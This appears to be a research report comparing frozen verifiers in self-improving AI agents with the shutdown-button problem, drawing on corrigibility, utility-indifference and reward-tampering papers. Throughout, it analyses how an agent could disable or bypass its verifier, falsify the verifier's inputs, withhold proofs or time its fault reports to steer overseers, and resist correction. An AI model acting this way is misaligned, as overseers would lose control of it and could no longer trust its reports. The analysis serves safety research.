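# Replacing a frozen verifier compared with disabling a shutdown button

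## The proof-checked agent and the agent with a shutdown button

A self-improving agent is an AI system that can change its own code, its tools, or the procedure by which it makes such changes. A bad change can affect everything the agent does afterwards, so some designers prevent it from modifying its verifier, the component that checks a proposed action or self-modification and blocks it if the check fails. A verifier protected in this way is called frozen. Research on shutdown buttons starts from a related worry, that a capable agent might resist being switched off, and has produced theorems about making an agent neutral towards the button. No published work appears to have fully examined whether the same theorems would make an agent neutral about having its verifier upgraded, replaced or removed, so any correspondence between the two problems has to be inferred from two separate literatures.

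### An agent that may not touch its checker

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. It may rewrite its planner, the code that decides which robot fetches what, but not its proof checker. The checker accepts a new planner only with a formal proof that it will do at least as well as the old one. The agent writes a planner that beats the old one in every simulation, but it cannot find a proof. The checker blocks the change, as the designers intended, and the agent keeps the old planner, which it expects to do worse. By its own estimate, it would do better with a more permissive checker or none.

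Some working systems roughly resemble the proof-checked agent. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Each generation, the agent rewrites its workflow, prompts and tools, while the Lean checker and the scoring code stay fixed. The fixed part runs the agent's code in separate processes, re-checks every proof, and reverts or rejects any edit to its own files. Over 15 generations, the solve rate on 244 held-out problems rose from 12.7% for the first agent to 45.1% for the best one, so an agent can improve a lot while its verifier stays frozen. However, Lean checks only the agent's proofs, not its edits to itself. A new version of the agent only has to run and return output in the right format.

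*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) checks the modifications themselves. Its gate adopts a candidate only when fresh test data support an improvement at a chosen error level, and candidates cannot rewrite the gate, its access to test data or its error accounting. Anyone who wants a new verifier has to make a separate case for it, because passing the old test does not authorize changing the test.

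Even with better engineering, a verifier that accepts only real improvements would still block some of them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models the verifier as a procedure that takes a current program p and a candidate q and always halts with a yes or a no. The procedure is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no such procedure is both. Let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 and score 0 otherwise, and let p output 0. Now build q so that it runs the verifier on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the verifier accepts and 1 if it rejects. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) If the verifier accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement on p, so the verifier is not sound. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement,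 so the verifier is not complete.

A sound frozen verifier must reject q, but the agent can run the verifier, see the rejection and know for certain that q is good. A new verifier that behaves like the old one but also accepts q would be sound and strictly better, although it would have a blocked candidate of its own. In principle, therefore, the frozen verifier and each of its replacements can always be improved. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. The candidate q is highly artificial, and Moser and colleagues also show that designers can have both soundness and a guarantee of finding some improvement, if the proposals contain one, once they limit the evaluation time and the number of proposals. Those guarantees hold only for the score under the time limit.

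### The suggester-verifier architecture

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the cleanest formal model of a proof-checked agent. It splits the agent into a capable but not fully trusted "suggester", a verifier, and a fallback policy that names a default action for every observation. Fallenstein and Soares give "do nothing" as an example of a default that is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

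The agent makes a single decision, as follows:

1. It makes one observation, o.
2. The proposer returns either an error or an action a, together with a formal proof in some theory T. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
3. The verifier checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the fallback action, π_fb(o).

The proof has to establish one particular sentence, the target theorem:

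EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o))

EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory, so that proofs can refer to it, and never has to compute its value. Fallenstein and Soares write sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb) for the whole policy, where σ is the proposer.

The agent takes a proposed action only if T proves that it is at least as good as the fallback action, which may itself be poor. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.50. The agent accepts a proposal worth 0.55 if it has a valid proof, but rejects one worth 0.90 without a proof and gets 0.50 instead. In return, the designers get a guarantee that the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback policy, because it either takes the fallback action or does something T proves is at least as good. This guarantee requires T to be sound, meaning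 that everything T proves is true.

This model treats self-modification as an ordinary action, because an action determines the agent's later internal state as well as its outward behaviour. To approve a successor (a later version of the agent, or a new agent that it builds) with the same architecture, the current agent must prove that the successor's fallback policy is at least as good as its own, and that the successor will do at least as well as that new fallback. The second proof requires the agent to trust whatever the successor's theory proves. The Löbian obstacle prevents this when the successor reasons as the agent does, because a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. An agent using ZFC therefore fails to justify some rewrites that look obviously safe to a human.

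The architecture does not freeze the verifier. A proposed action may install a different checker with a different theory, and the current checker treats it like any other action. The definitions imply that the checker will approve its own removal if T proves that running without a checker is at least as good as the fallback action. The target theorem concerns expected utility and does not cover the integrity of the verifier. Designers who want a frozen verifier have to add a rule, either by requiring the proof to cover the checker's survival or, as Li and colleagues do, by protecting the code from outside.

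The proof-checked design descends from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change useful. The design still has advocates, including Amin, who argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that people can prove properties of a system that rewrites itself if each change must come with a proof.

### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an agent that has no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. A corrigible agent also does not deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Replacing a verifier is an alteration, so the definition covers it. Their mathematical analysis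 addresses the smaller problem of a shutdown button.

Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which from an observation o. Finally it takes a second action, a₂. It chooses both actions to maximise the expectation of a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂), which the designers must assemble from two parts. Normal utility, U_N, is the function the agent should maximise while no correction takes place. It is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals and may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues list five desiderata for the combined function:

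1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination, using U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether it is pressed. In a made-up example, normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. The agent can persuade the programmers to make a press less likely, cutting the chance to one tenth, but the effort reduces the value of normal operation to 9. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the programmers alone yields an expected utility of 5, while persuading them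 yields 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent does better by making a press more likely. Leaving the programmers alone yields 15, while raising the chance to nine tenths with the same effort yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Interfering stops being worthwhile only when the two outcomes are worth about the same. Soares and colleagues prove the general versions of both failures. Utility indifference is an attempt to prevent them by automatically adding a compensating term, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

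In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five desiderata. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims a method that satisfies all of them except the one about successors, for which it offers an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims the same four for a single decision, using a utility function that ranks its goals in strict order of priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's narrower version of the problem, which requires only that the agent shut down when the button is pressed and neither prevent nor cause a press. The desideratum about successors is the one repeatedly left out. The best-supported shutdown results are therefore weakest on the requirement that matters most for an agent that rewrites itself under a frozen verifier, since producing successors is almost all it does.

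### Two correspondences

An authorised replacement, in which the overseers install a different verifier, corresponds to pressing the button. Tampering, in which the agent weakens, bypasses or removes its verifier, corresponds to disabling the button.

The literature on switches gives both pairings some support. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, treats shutdown as one case of a wider "switch problem", in which a switch moves the agent from one utility function to another and the agent should preserve the switch without trying to cause or prevent its use. The agent shuts down if the new function rewards doing so. Switching from one verifier to another is a natural further case, though it changes which actions are allowed and may leave the utility function unchanged. The same article explains that an agent able to edit its own code would delete a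 shutdown routine that its programmers had merely added, because the routine interferes with the agent's goal and is not part of it. The same reasoning applies to a proof checker, at least if the agent expects the checker to hinder its goal more than help it.

A result about pressing a shutdown button does not automatically apply to disabling it. Likewise, a result about authorised replacement of a verifier does not automatically apply to tampering with one. An agent could be neutral about which verifier its overseers install and still bypass whichever one is in place. Another agent could refrain from tampering with its current verifier but guard it so closely that even the overseers cannot replace it.

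In an intermediate case, an agent might persuade its overseers to install a laxer verifier, for instance by withholding proofs so that the current one looks needlessly strict. Although the overseers would have authorised the replacement, the agent would in effect have weakened its own verifier, violating the desideratum against causing the shutdown button to be pressed. But a ban on causing any replacement would be too strong, because overseers would presumably want an agent to tell them if it found a bug in its verifier. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops that desideratum for a similar reason: an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage its own shutdown.

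### Four changes to a verifier

"Replace the verifier" can mean at least four different things, whereas pressing the shutdown button always means the same thing. The notation sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb) helps to distinguish the four. The last column of the table gives inferences from the model about the effect that an agent maximising U_N would probably expect.

| Change | What it alters | What passes the check | Expected effect on U_N |
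|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, of equal strength | The checking program; T stays the same | The same proposals, sooner | None, or a small gain |
| Stronger | The theory T | More proposals | A gain |
| Different safety specification | The target theorem | Different proposals | A gain or a loss |
| No verifier | The check itself | Everything | A gain, if the agent trusts its proposer |

A faster verifier of equal strength looks harmless, and a proof partly supports that impression. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a checker that uses random tests and sometimes errs. If the designers replace it with a majority vote over N independent runs of the same check, the error falls to at most e^(−N/18) while the set of tasks with an acceptable solution stays the same. Lu says that any other new checker must be shown to be sound again, and that well-formed code is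 no evidence of soundness. Speed can still matter to the agent, because if the checker has one minute per proposal, a faster one will get through proofs that used to time out. The safest change of this kind is a conservative replacement, a new verifier that accepts only conclusions the old one could also have accepted, perhaps by a longer proof.

A new verifier may prove more than the old one because it is stronger or because it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, so an agent that used one would have all its blocked proposals approved at once. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes the general point that a higher acceptance rate does not show that a revised verifier is better, and that the revision cannot be judged by its own standards alone. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the old and new evaluators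 on the same frozen set of candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. In the warehouse, the overseers would give both checkers the same hundred rejected planners and then test, under independent supervision, the ones on which the checkers disagree.

Changing the safety specification changes what the verifier checks. The overseers might also require every proof to show that the chance of injuring a worker stays below some limit. An agent that still maximises the old U_N would expect to lose by this, since proposals it values would now fail. Of the four changes, this one is closest to the original shutdown problem. A compromise checker cannot resolve a conflict between the old and new specifications. Lu proves that if no answer to some input satisfies both specifications, a checker that is sound for both must reject every answer to that input.

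Removing the verifier leaves the proposer alone to determine the agent's actions. Every action that was available before still is, so an agent that trusts its own estimates expects to lose nothing and probably to gain. An agent that knew its proposer was unreliable might prefer to keep the verifier, since it protects both U_N and the overseers. A shutdown button rarely gives an agent that kind of protection.

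The signs in the table affect whether results about one agent carry over to the other. Pressing the shutdown button is a loss under almost any utility function, so researchers worry mostly about agents that resist it. Several changes to a verifier are gains, and for those the agent working to bring the change about is a greater worry than resistance.

### One press, many checks

The two devices differ most visibly in timing. A shutdown button acts once and ends the agent's activity, whereas a verifier acts at every step. If the verifier is replaced, the agent keeps working under the new one.

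Because the verifier acts repeatedly, its errors add up. Wu and colleagues handle this with an error budget that covers the agent's whole run. For a total risk of 5%, one of their schedules allows the first check a 2.5% chance of a false acceptance, the second about 0.8% and the tenth about 0.05%, so the sum never exceeds 5% however long the agent runs. They warn that a restart must not silently reset the count. Replacing the verifier makes that mistake easy to make. Such a budget covers only the declared score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score that the verifier can measure but lowers the true one.

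The agent also keeps acting after the verifier is replaced, so what happens then matters to it. In the three-step model, the agent takes only one more action after the button is pressed, and U_S alone determines which action is best. After a verifier change, the agent pursues U_N for as long as it runs, with more or less freedom than before, and it can anticipate that difference from its first decision.

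Shutdown research does include one case in which the agent resumes acting after the button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied interruptibility, where a button forces a learning agent to do nothing for a few rounds and then releases it. They showed that some standard algorithms do not learn to avoid the button. As Arbital points out, the result covers only agents that do not reason about themselves and cannot modify their own code.

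## Causal models of why an agent would tamper with its verifier

An agent that is not specially designed to stay neutral has a reason to tamper with its verifier only if tampering changes something its utility depends on. Causal diagrams help show when this is the case.

### Paths from decision to utility

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. The nodes stand for the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant variables, and the arrows show what influences what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has over a variable X when controlling X is a means of obtaining utility. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the utility.

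In one example, a program recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have a reason to change those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. The designers can stop changed opinions from affecting the program's utility by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

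The formal definition requires that E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for every optimal policy. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its best decision. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if it made that decision but X took the value it would have had under some other option, d.

Suppose the warehouse agent has a fallback worth 0.50 and an unproven planner worth 0.90, and the effort of disabling the checker reduces its utility by 0.05. The agent does best by disabling the checker and installing the planner, which gives it 0.85. If it made the effort but the checker kept working, it would be left with the fallback and get 0.45. The difference of 0.40 is the utility it gains by controlling the checker. If the agent instead finds a valid proof for the planner, it gets 0.90 whether or not the checker works, so controlling the checker is worth nothing, even though the diagram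 has not changed.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can establish the absence of an incentive but never its presence, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Designers get the firmest guarantee by removing a path. Li and colleagues in effect do this by preventing the agent from editing the Lean checker, which deletes the arrow from the agent's decision to the verifier. The agent might still benefit from controlling the verifier if it could, so the guarantee depends on the diagram being accurate. A bug in the software that protects the checker would restore the arrow.

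### A verifier that only gates actions

In the suggester-verifier architecture, the causal path runs from the decision to tamper, through the verifier and the executed action, to U_N. Tampering gives the agent more options, and the agent expects to gain from it whenever it rates the best blocked proposal above the best permitted one by more than what it would lose by tampering.

The agent's incentive to tamper grows over time if its proposer keeps finding improvements that the verifier rejects for lack of proof. If all its good proposals pass, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering.

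The closest published analysis is Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and add a rule that can replace the agent's chosen action with another. The rule could represent a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions, or one who inspects the agent's neural network and lets it proceed only if satisfied. They distinguish two ways around the rule. The agent can steer the world into a state where the rule is weaker, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also adapt its own behaviour so that the rule lets its actions through, as did one agent they cite, which learned to fool a trained action filter. For a proof checker, the first would correspond to rewriting the checker's code, and the second to finding a proposal that exploits a bug in it.

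Whether an agent learns to do either depends on its learning algorithm. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward have both incentives. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has neither. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s from the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′. That includes actions the gate would block, so the algorithm values every later state as if the agent could do anything there. A Q-learner in the warehouse would rate a state with a working checker as highly as the same state with a broken one, and disabling the checker would only waste a step. By contrast, a version of the algorithm Sarsa that learns from the action actually carried out does register the loss, and may come to prefer states where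 the gate is weaker.

Q-learning achieves this neutrality by misjudging the agent's future. The warehouse agent would keep proposing planners that the checker rejects, and Langlois and Everitt note that such agents also fail to avoid damaging themselves. It is unclear how well the result would carry over to a strict verifier, because Q-learning estimates an action's value from the results of taking it, and a strict verifier never lets the agent take a blocked action. The result also assumes that the learning rule stays fixed, whereas a self-improving agent might rewrite it.

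### A verifier whose approval is the reward

Suppose the designers train the proposer by giving it a point for every change the verifier approves. The causal path now runs from the decision, through the verifier and its approvals, to the utility, and the state of the warehouse no longer affects the utility. The agent gains from tampering whenever doing so would get it more approvals, even if it has no good planner to propose.

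The most useful kind of tampering also depends on the agent's motive. An agent that only needs to get past the verifier does equally well with no verifier or with one that accepts everything. An agent that earns points from approvals would stop earning them if it deleted the verifier, so it does best with one that accepts everything. Once it has such a verifier, it has a reason to defend it against the overseers. A proposer trained on the approvals of the verifier that gates it could have both motives.

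Researchers have proposed a way to weaken the motive that comes from the reward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) compares agents that ask for feedback on the action they are taking with decoupled agents, which ask about a separately sampled action. If an action corrupts the feedback, a decoupled agent credits the corrupted approval to some other action, so tampering gives it no special advantage. In the warehouse, the designers would train the proposer on the checker's verdict about one planner while the agent tried out another. This works only for approval used as a training signal, not for a gate, which has to check the change that is about to take effect.

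### Judging the future by today's reward function

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study agents that can change their own reward function. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. On two other squares, the agent can switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

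One remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed for the Gödel machine, is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. At time k, it adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t and Θ_t are the state and the reward function's settings at time t. Changing the later settings then does not in itself increase the total. But those settings still determine what the agent does later, and its behaviour depends on whether it takes this into account when planning.

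An agent that takes later changes to its reward function into account expects that visiting the user would make it start collecting diamonds. That would be a loss under its current reward function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores later changes plans as though its current reward function would control all its future actions. It neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, so it ends up gathering diamonds, as the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

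If the verifier's approval is the reward, the verifier is part of the reward function, and the comparison with a shutdown button is fairly direct. An agent that considers later changes to the verifier would protect the current one from both its own edits and authorised replacement. An agent that ignores such changes would have no reason to tamper with the verifier or resist its replacement.

The proofs of these results require the reward function to be "private", meaning that it cannot directly affect the state of the world. A gating verifier breaks this assumption because it substitutes the fallback action for the agent's proposal. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function could still foresee that a weaker gate would let more of its plans through, and would tamper for the same reason as a standard agent. An agent that considers such changes could also foresee this.

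The designers could try to extend the remedy by making the agent plan as though its current verifier would check all its future actions. Everitt and colleagues apply the same method to the agent's predictive model and expect it to be useful well beyond reward tampering. Such an agent would expect to gain nothing by weakening the verifier for later and lose nothing if the overseers replaced it. This is inferred from their method, and they do not prove it. The agent would still have a reason to look for bugs in the current verifier, because it would benefit from getting a flawed proposal approved now, whatever it assumes about later checks.

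An agent can also leave the program intact and corrupt its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its own view, which the reward function then counts. The warehouse agent might leave the proof checker alone and falsify the stock records that its proofs start from. When the agent and the reward function share the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate because it needs them too. Designers may have good reasons to give a verifier its own sensors, but doing so would remove this reason for the agent to leave the verifier's inputs alone.

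### Preserving the goal does not preserve the verifier

According to a well-known argument, capable agents will protect their own goals because a future self with different goals would be worse at achieving the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent repeatedly chooses both an action in the world and its own next policy or utility function. They compare three kinds of agent.

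| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Gives itself a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | The current one | Whichever one it installs | Makes only harmless modifications |

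For the realistic agent, they prove that

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that the agent actually reaches. In words, the action its policy chooses at time t is worth as much, by the original utility function, as the action its original policy would have chosen. The proof works by induction. Installing a policy that would act worse later lowers the expected value of the present decision, so an agent that decides optimally does not install it. Bill Hibbard had an earlier result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but it established only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies.

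The theorem does not extend to a verifier that is separate from the goal. Suppose first that the verifier is part of the agent's policy. The theorem assumes that the original policy is optimal by the agent's utility function, and a policy that yields 0.50 when 0.90 is available is not optimal. If the verifier never lowers the agent's utility, the assumption can hold, but then the agent may drop the verifier, since its actions are just as good without it.

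If the checker is outside the agent, disabling it is an ordinary action in the world. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a chess-playing agent. Their theorem implies that the agent would not replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, but they add that it might still alter the chessboard program so that it appears to be winning. In the warehouse, goal preservation would make tampering more persistent, because every later version of the agent would still want the planner worth 0.90.

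The designers could write the checker into the utility function, but that creates other problems. The theorem assumes that utility does not depend on the agent's record of self-modifications, so it would not cover an agent that gets utility for leaving an internal checker unmodified. The 2016 paper also concedes that a realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. An agent that valued its present checker for its own sake would presumably resist an authorised replacement in the same way.

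The theorem also applies only to perfectly rational agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that self-modification can make an imperfect agent's performance deteriorate exponentially. They consider agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future incorrectly. An agent with an unreliable proposer has at least some of these faults, so the theorem does not cover it.

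### When the agent wants a verifier

The same causal path that can give an agent an incentive to disable its verifier can also give it an incentive to repair the verifier. A verifier blocks faulty successors as well as good ones, and a faulty successor can do lasting damage to U_N. Whether the agent has an incentive to keep the verifier depends on whether it expects to lose more from accepting faulty successors or from blocking good ones. Off-switch games quantify this tradeoff.

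*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a condition for the analogous case of human overseers who can override an agent. If the agent sees no corrective value in being overridden, the possibility is purely a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. An agent that is certain of its goal may still see such value, because it may expect the overseers to catch mistakes in how it pursues that goal. A verifier can offer the same benefit without giving the agent any new information about its goals. But the benefit probably shrinks as the agent improves, because the verifier has fewer mistakes to catch, while the good proposals it blocks are still a drawback.

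In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) gives a broader reason for caution: a more capable successor threatens an AI in much the same way as a more capable AI threatens humans. He imagines that designers train an AI to make paper clips, but it comes to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes. It then trains a more capable successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The designers would consider the successor an improvement, but the first AI would consider it a failure and a rival for metal. Copying the objective does not prevent this, because neither system's real goal is the objective, and neither can easily read its real goal from its own parameters.

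Salib's argument is weaker for the agents that Fallenstein and Soares describe. These agents have an explicit definition of expected utility, which they can pass on to a successor. The Löbian obstacle still gives them some reason to be cautious, but it is different from Salib's reasons.

Even where Salib's argument applies, it gives the agent a reason to want some verifier, not necessarily the one it has. A verifier that counted paper clips would approve the successor that casts them, which is the successor the first AI fears. It would also block a successor that was devoted to bending metal but made fewer paper clips. The agent would want a verifier that tested for loyalty to its own goals, but his point about unreadable goals suggests that it could not specify one.

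Salib also predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if AIs get to decide. He thinks AIs will learn to recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, and will be able to improve themselves before they can align their successors. An AI that could improve itself but not align its successors would therefore wait. The argument is weakest in assuming that an AI that recognises the danger will act on it. As evidence that AIs recognise it, Salib reports that GPT-4 could explain the argument, but a model can explain an argument without using it to plan. An agent might also decide that the gain is worth the risk, particularly if it changes itself in small steps. Salib treats running the same system on faster hardware as a fairly low-risk improvement.

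Working systems do not settle why an agent would tamper with its verifier. Li and colleagues' agents rewrote themselves only because the surrounding program called for a rewrite each generation. Salib's argument applies to systems that understand their own goals and act on them, not to tools that people use to improve AI.

If an agent did fear its successors, it would have less reason to remove its verifier but more reason to stop its overseers from installing a laxer one, even though that replacement would be authorised. Salib suggests that such AIs might sabotage human efforts to build better systems by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code.

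## The utility indifference theorems applied to replacing a verifier

An agent that expects to do better under one verifier than another has a reason to influence which one its overseers install. Designers could try to remove that reason by adding to the agent's utility when a replacement is unfavourable to it and subtracting when one is favourable. Soares and colleagues worked out the mathematics of such adjustments for a shutdown button. The application to verifiers, including the warehouse examples and their numbers, is this report's inference.

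### Why a fixed payoff fails

The simplest compensation is a constant, c, which the agent gets for shutting down after somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues' Theorems 1 and 2 generalize the two failures described earlier. If c is too low, the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press, and if c is too high, it will give up some to cause one.

In the earlier example, normal operation was worth 10 and interfering reduced that by 1. Leaving the programmers alone is then worth 5 + 0.5c, making them less likely to press the button is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, and making them more likely to press it is worth 0.9 + 0.9c. The agent leaves the programmers alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduces the value by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to roughly 9.78 to 10.03. The programmers therefore have to set c more precisely when they are easier to manipulate.

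Even a constant that makes an agent exactly indifferent to shutdown goes out of date when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it much more to lose from a shutdown. A constant meant to offset the replacement of a verifier would go out of date faster, because it would have to match the difference in value between the two verifiers, and that difference changes whenever the proposer finds a plan that one of them accepts and the other rejects.

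### The compensating term

Utility indifference replaces the constant with a term that the agent calculates from its own expectations. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects after one. f does not vary with the second action, a₂, so it cannot change which second action is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f depends on the agent's later behaviour and that behaviour depends on U.

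For a verifier, the event is an authorised replacement. The agent keeps the same goal afterwards, so U_N takes the place of U_S:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | the old verifier stays; a₁] − E[U_N | the overseers replace it; a₁]

Suppose the warehouse agent expects a utility of 10 under its old verifier and 14 under a looser one. Then f is −4. If the new verifier is stricter and the agent expects only 7, f is +3. Either way, the agent expects 10 in total. The overseers do not need to know any of these numbers.

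Armstrong, who invented the technique, gives a more vivid example in *Proper value learning through indifference*. Gandhi should agree to become a mass murderer for a price equal to the difference, by his present values, between what he would do if unchanged and what he would do as a murderer. The example fits a verifier well because the agent judges both futures by the same U_N.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the closest published formula, a corrective reward for an agent that changes from policy π and reward R to policy π′ and reward R′. The correction equals the future reward the agent expected under the old pair minus what it expects under the new one. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) suggests that all indifference results are corrective rewards of this kind. Replacing a verifier leaves the reward unchanged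 but changes the policy the agent carries out, because the new verifier lets different proposals through. Armstrong and O'Rourke cover that case for two learning algorithms. Q-learning needs no correction, while Sarsa needs one proportional to the difference in value between the action the old policy would have taken and the one the new policy takes. The Q-learning result agrees with Langlois and Everitt's finding that Q-learning ignores a gate on its actions.

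### What the theorems guarantee

With f in place, Soares and colleagues prove three things:

- Theorem 3: after a press, the agent acts as a U_S-maximiser and shuts down.
- Theorem 4: the agent ranks its first actions by E[U_N | no press; a₁] alone, so it will not pay anything to change the chance of a press.
- Theorem 5: until it learns whether somebody has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will. If nobody does, it goes on acting like a U_N-maximiser.

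In the proof of Theorem 4, the agent's expected utility without a press is E[U_N | no press; a₁] by definition. With a press, it is E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁), and the U_S terms cancel, leaving the same quantity. The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect the agent's expected utility.

Suppose the chance of a replacement in the warehouse is one half. The agent can raise that chance to nine tenths or lower it to one tenth, at a loss of 0.1 whichever verifier it ends up with. It would want to raise the chance if the new verifier were looser and lower it if the new verifier were stricter.

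| Replacement | Leave the overseers alone | Interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, no compensation | 12 | 13.5 |
| Stricter, no compensation | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Either, with compensation | 10 | 9.9 |

Without compensation, the agent interferes in both cases. With it, interfering only wastes 0.1.

The guarantee covers the overseers' decision but not tampering. By the counterpart of Theorem 5, the agent behaves like a U_N-maximiser that expects to keep its old verifier forever. If such an agent can get 0.85 by disabling the verifier and only 0.50 by obeying it, it disables the verifier, and f does not prevent this. Indifference could make tampering more attractive, because an ordinary agent that expected a looser verifier next month might wait for it, while an indifferent agent plans as though the verifier will never be replaced.

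Theorem 3 is also much less useful when a verifier is replaced. U_S rewards shutting down, so an agent that maximises it after a press does what the programmers asked, but an agent that maximises U_N after a replacement has no particular reason to obey the new verifier.

### Managing the news

Theorem 5 has an awkward consequence even for shutdown buttons. In Soares and colleagues' example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 utils (units of utility) for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 utils. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The term f raises the value of the case where the button is pressed to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 utils with the arm and builds it. The agent acts as if arranging to press the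 button after tails makes tails less likely, though the arm has no effect on the coin.

The warehouse agent could do the same with replacements. Suppose demand next quarter is equally likely to be high, worth 16 to the agent, or low, worth 4, so the agent expects 10. It then adopts a policy of reporting faults in its checker only when demand is low, knowing that the overseers will then replace it. The old checker now stays in place only when demand is high, so the agent expects 16, and it would give up almost 6 units of real value for this arrangement.

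Even if all the fault reports were true, the overseers would get a distorted picture, because they would hear about faults only in bad quarters. They might also meet resistance if they planned to upgrade the checker after a record quarter, because the agent would try to change their minds. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent has a reason to remove any mechanism that triggers a button press after good news, even if that means modifying the programmers.

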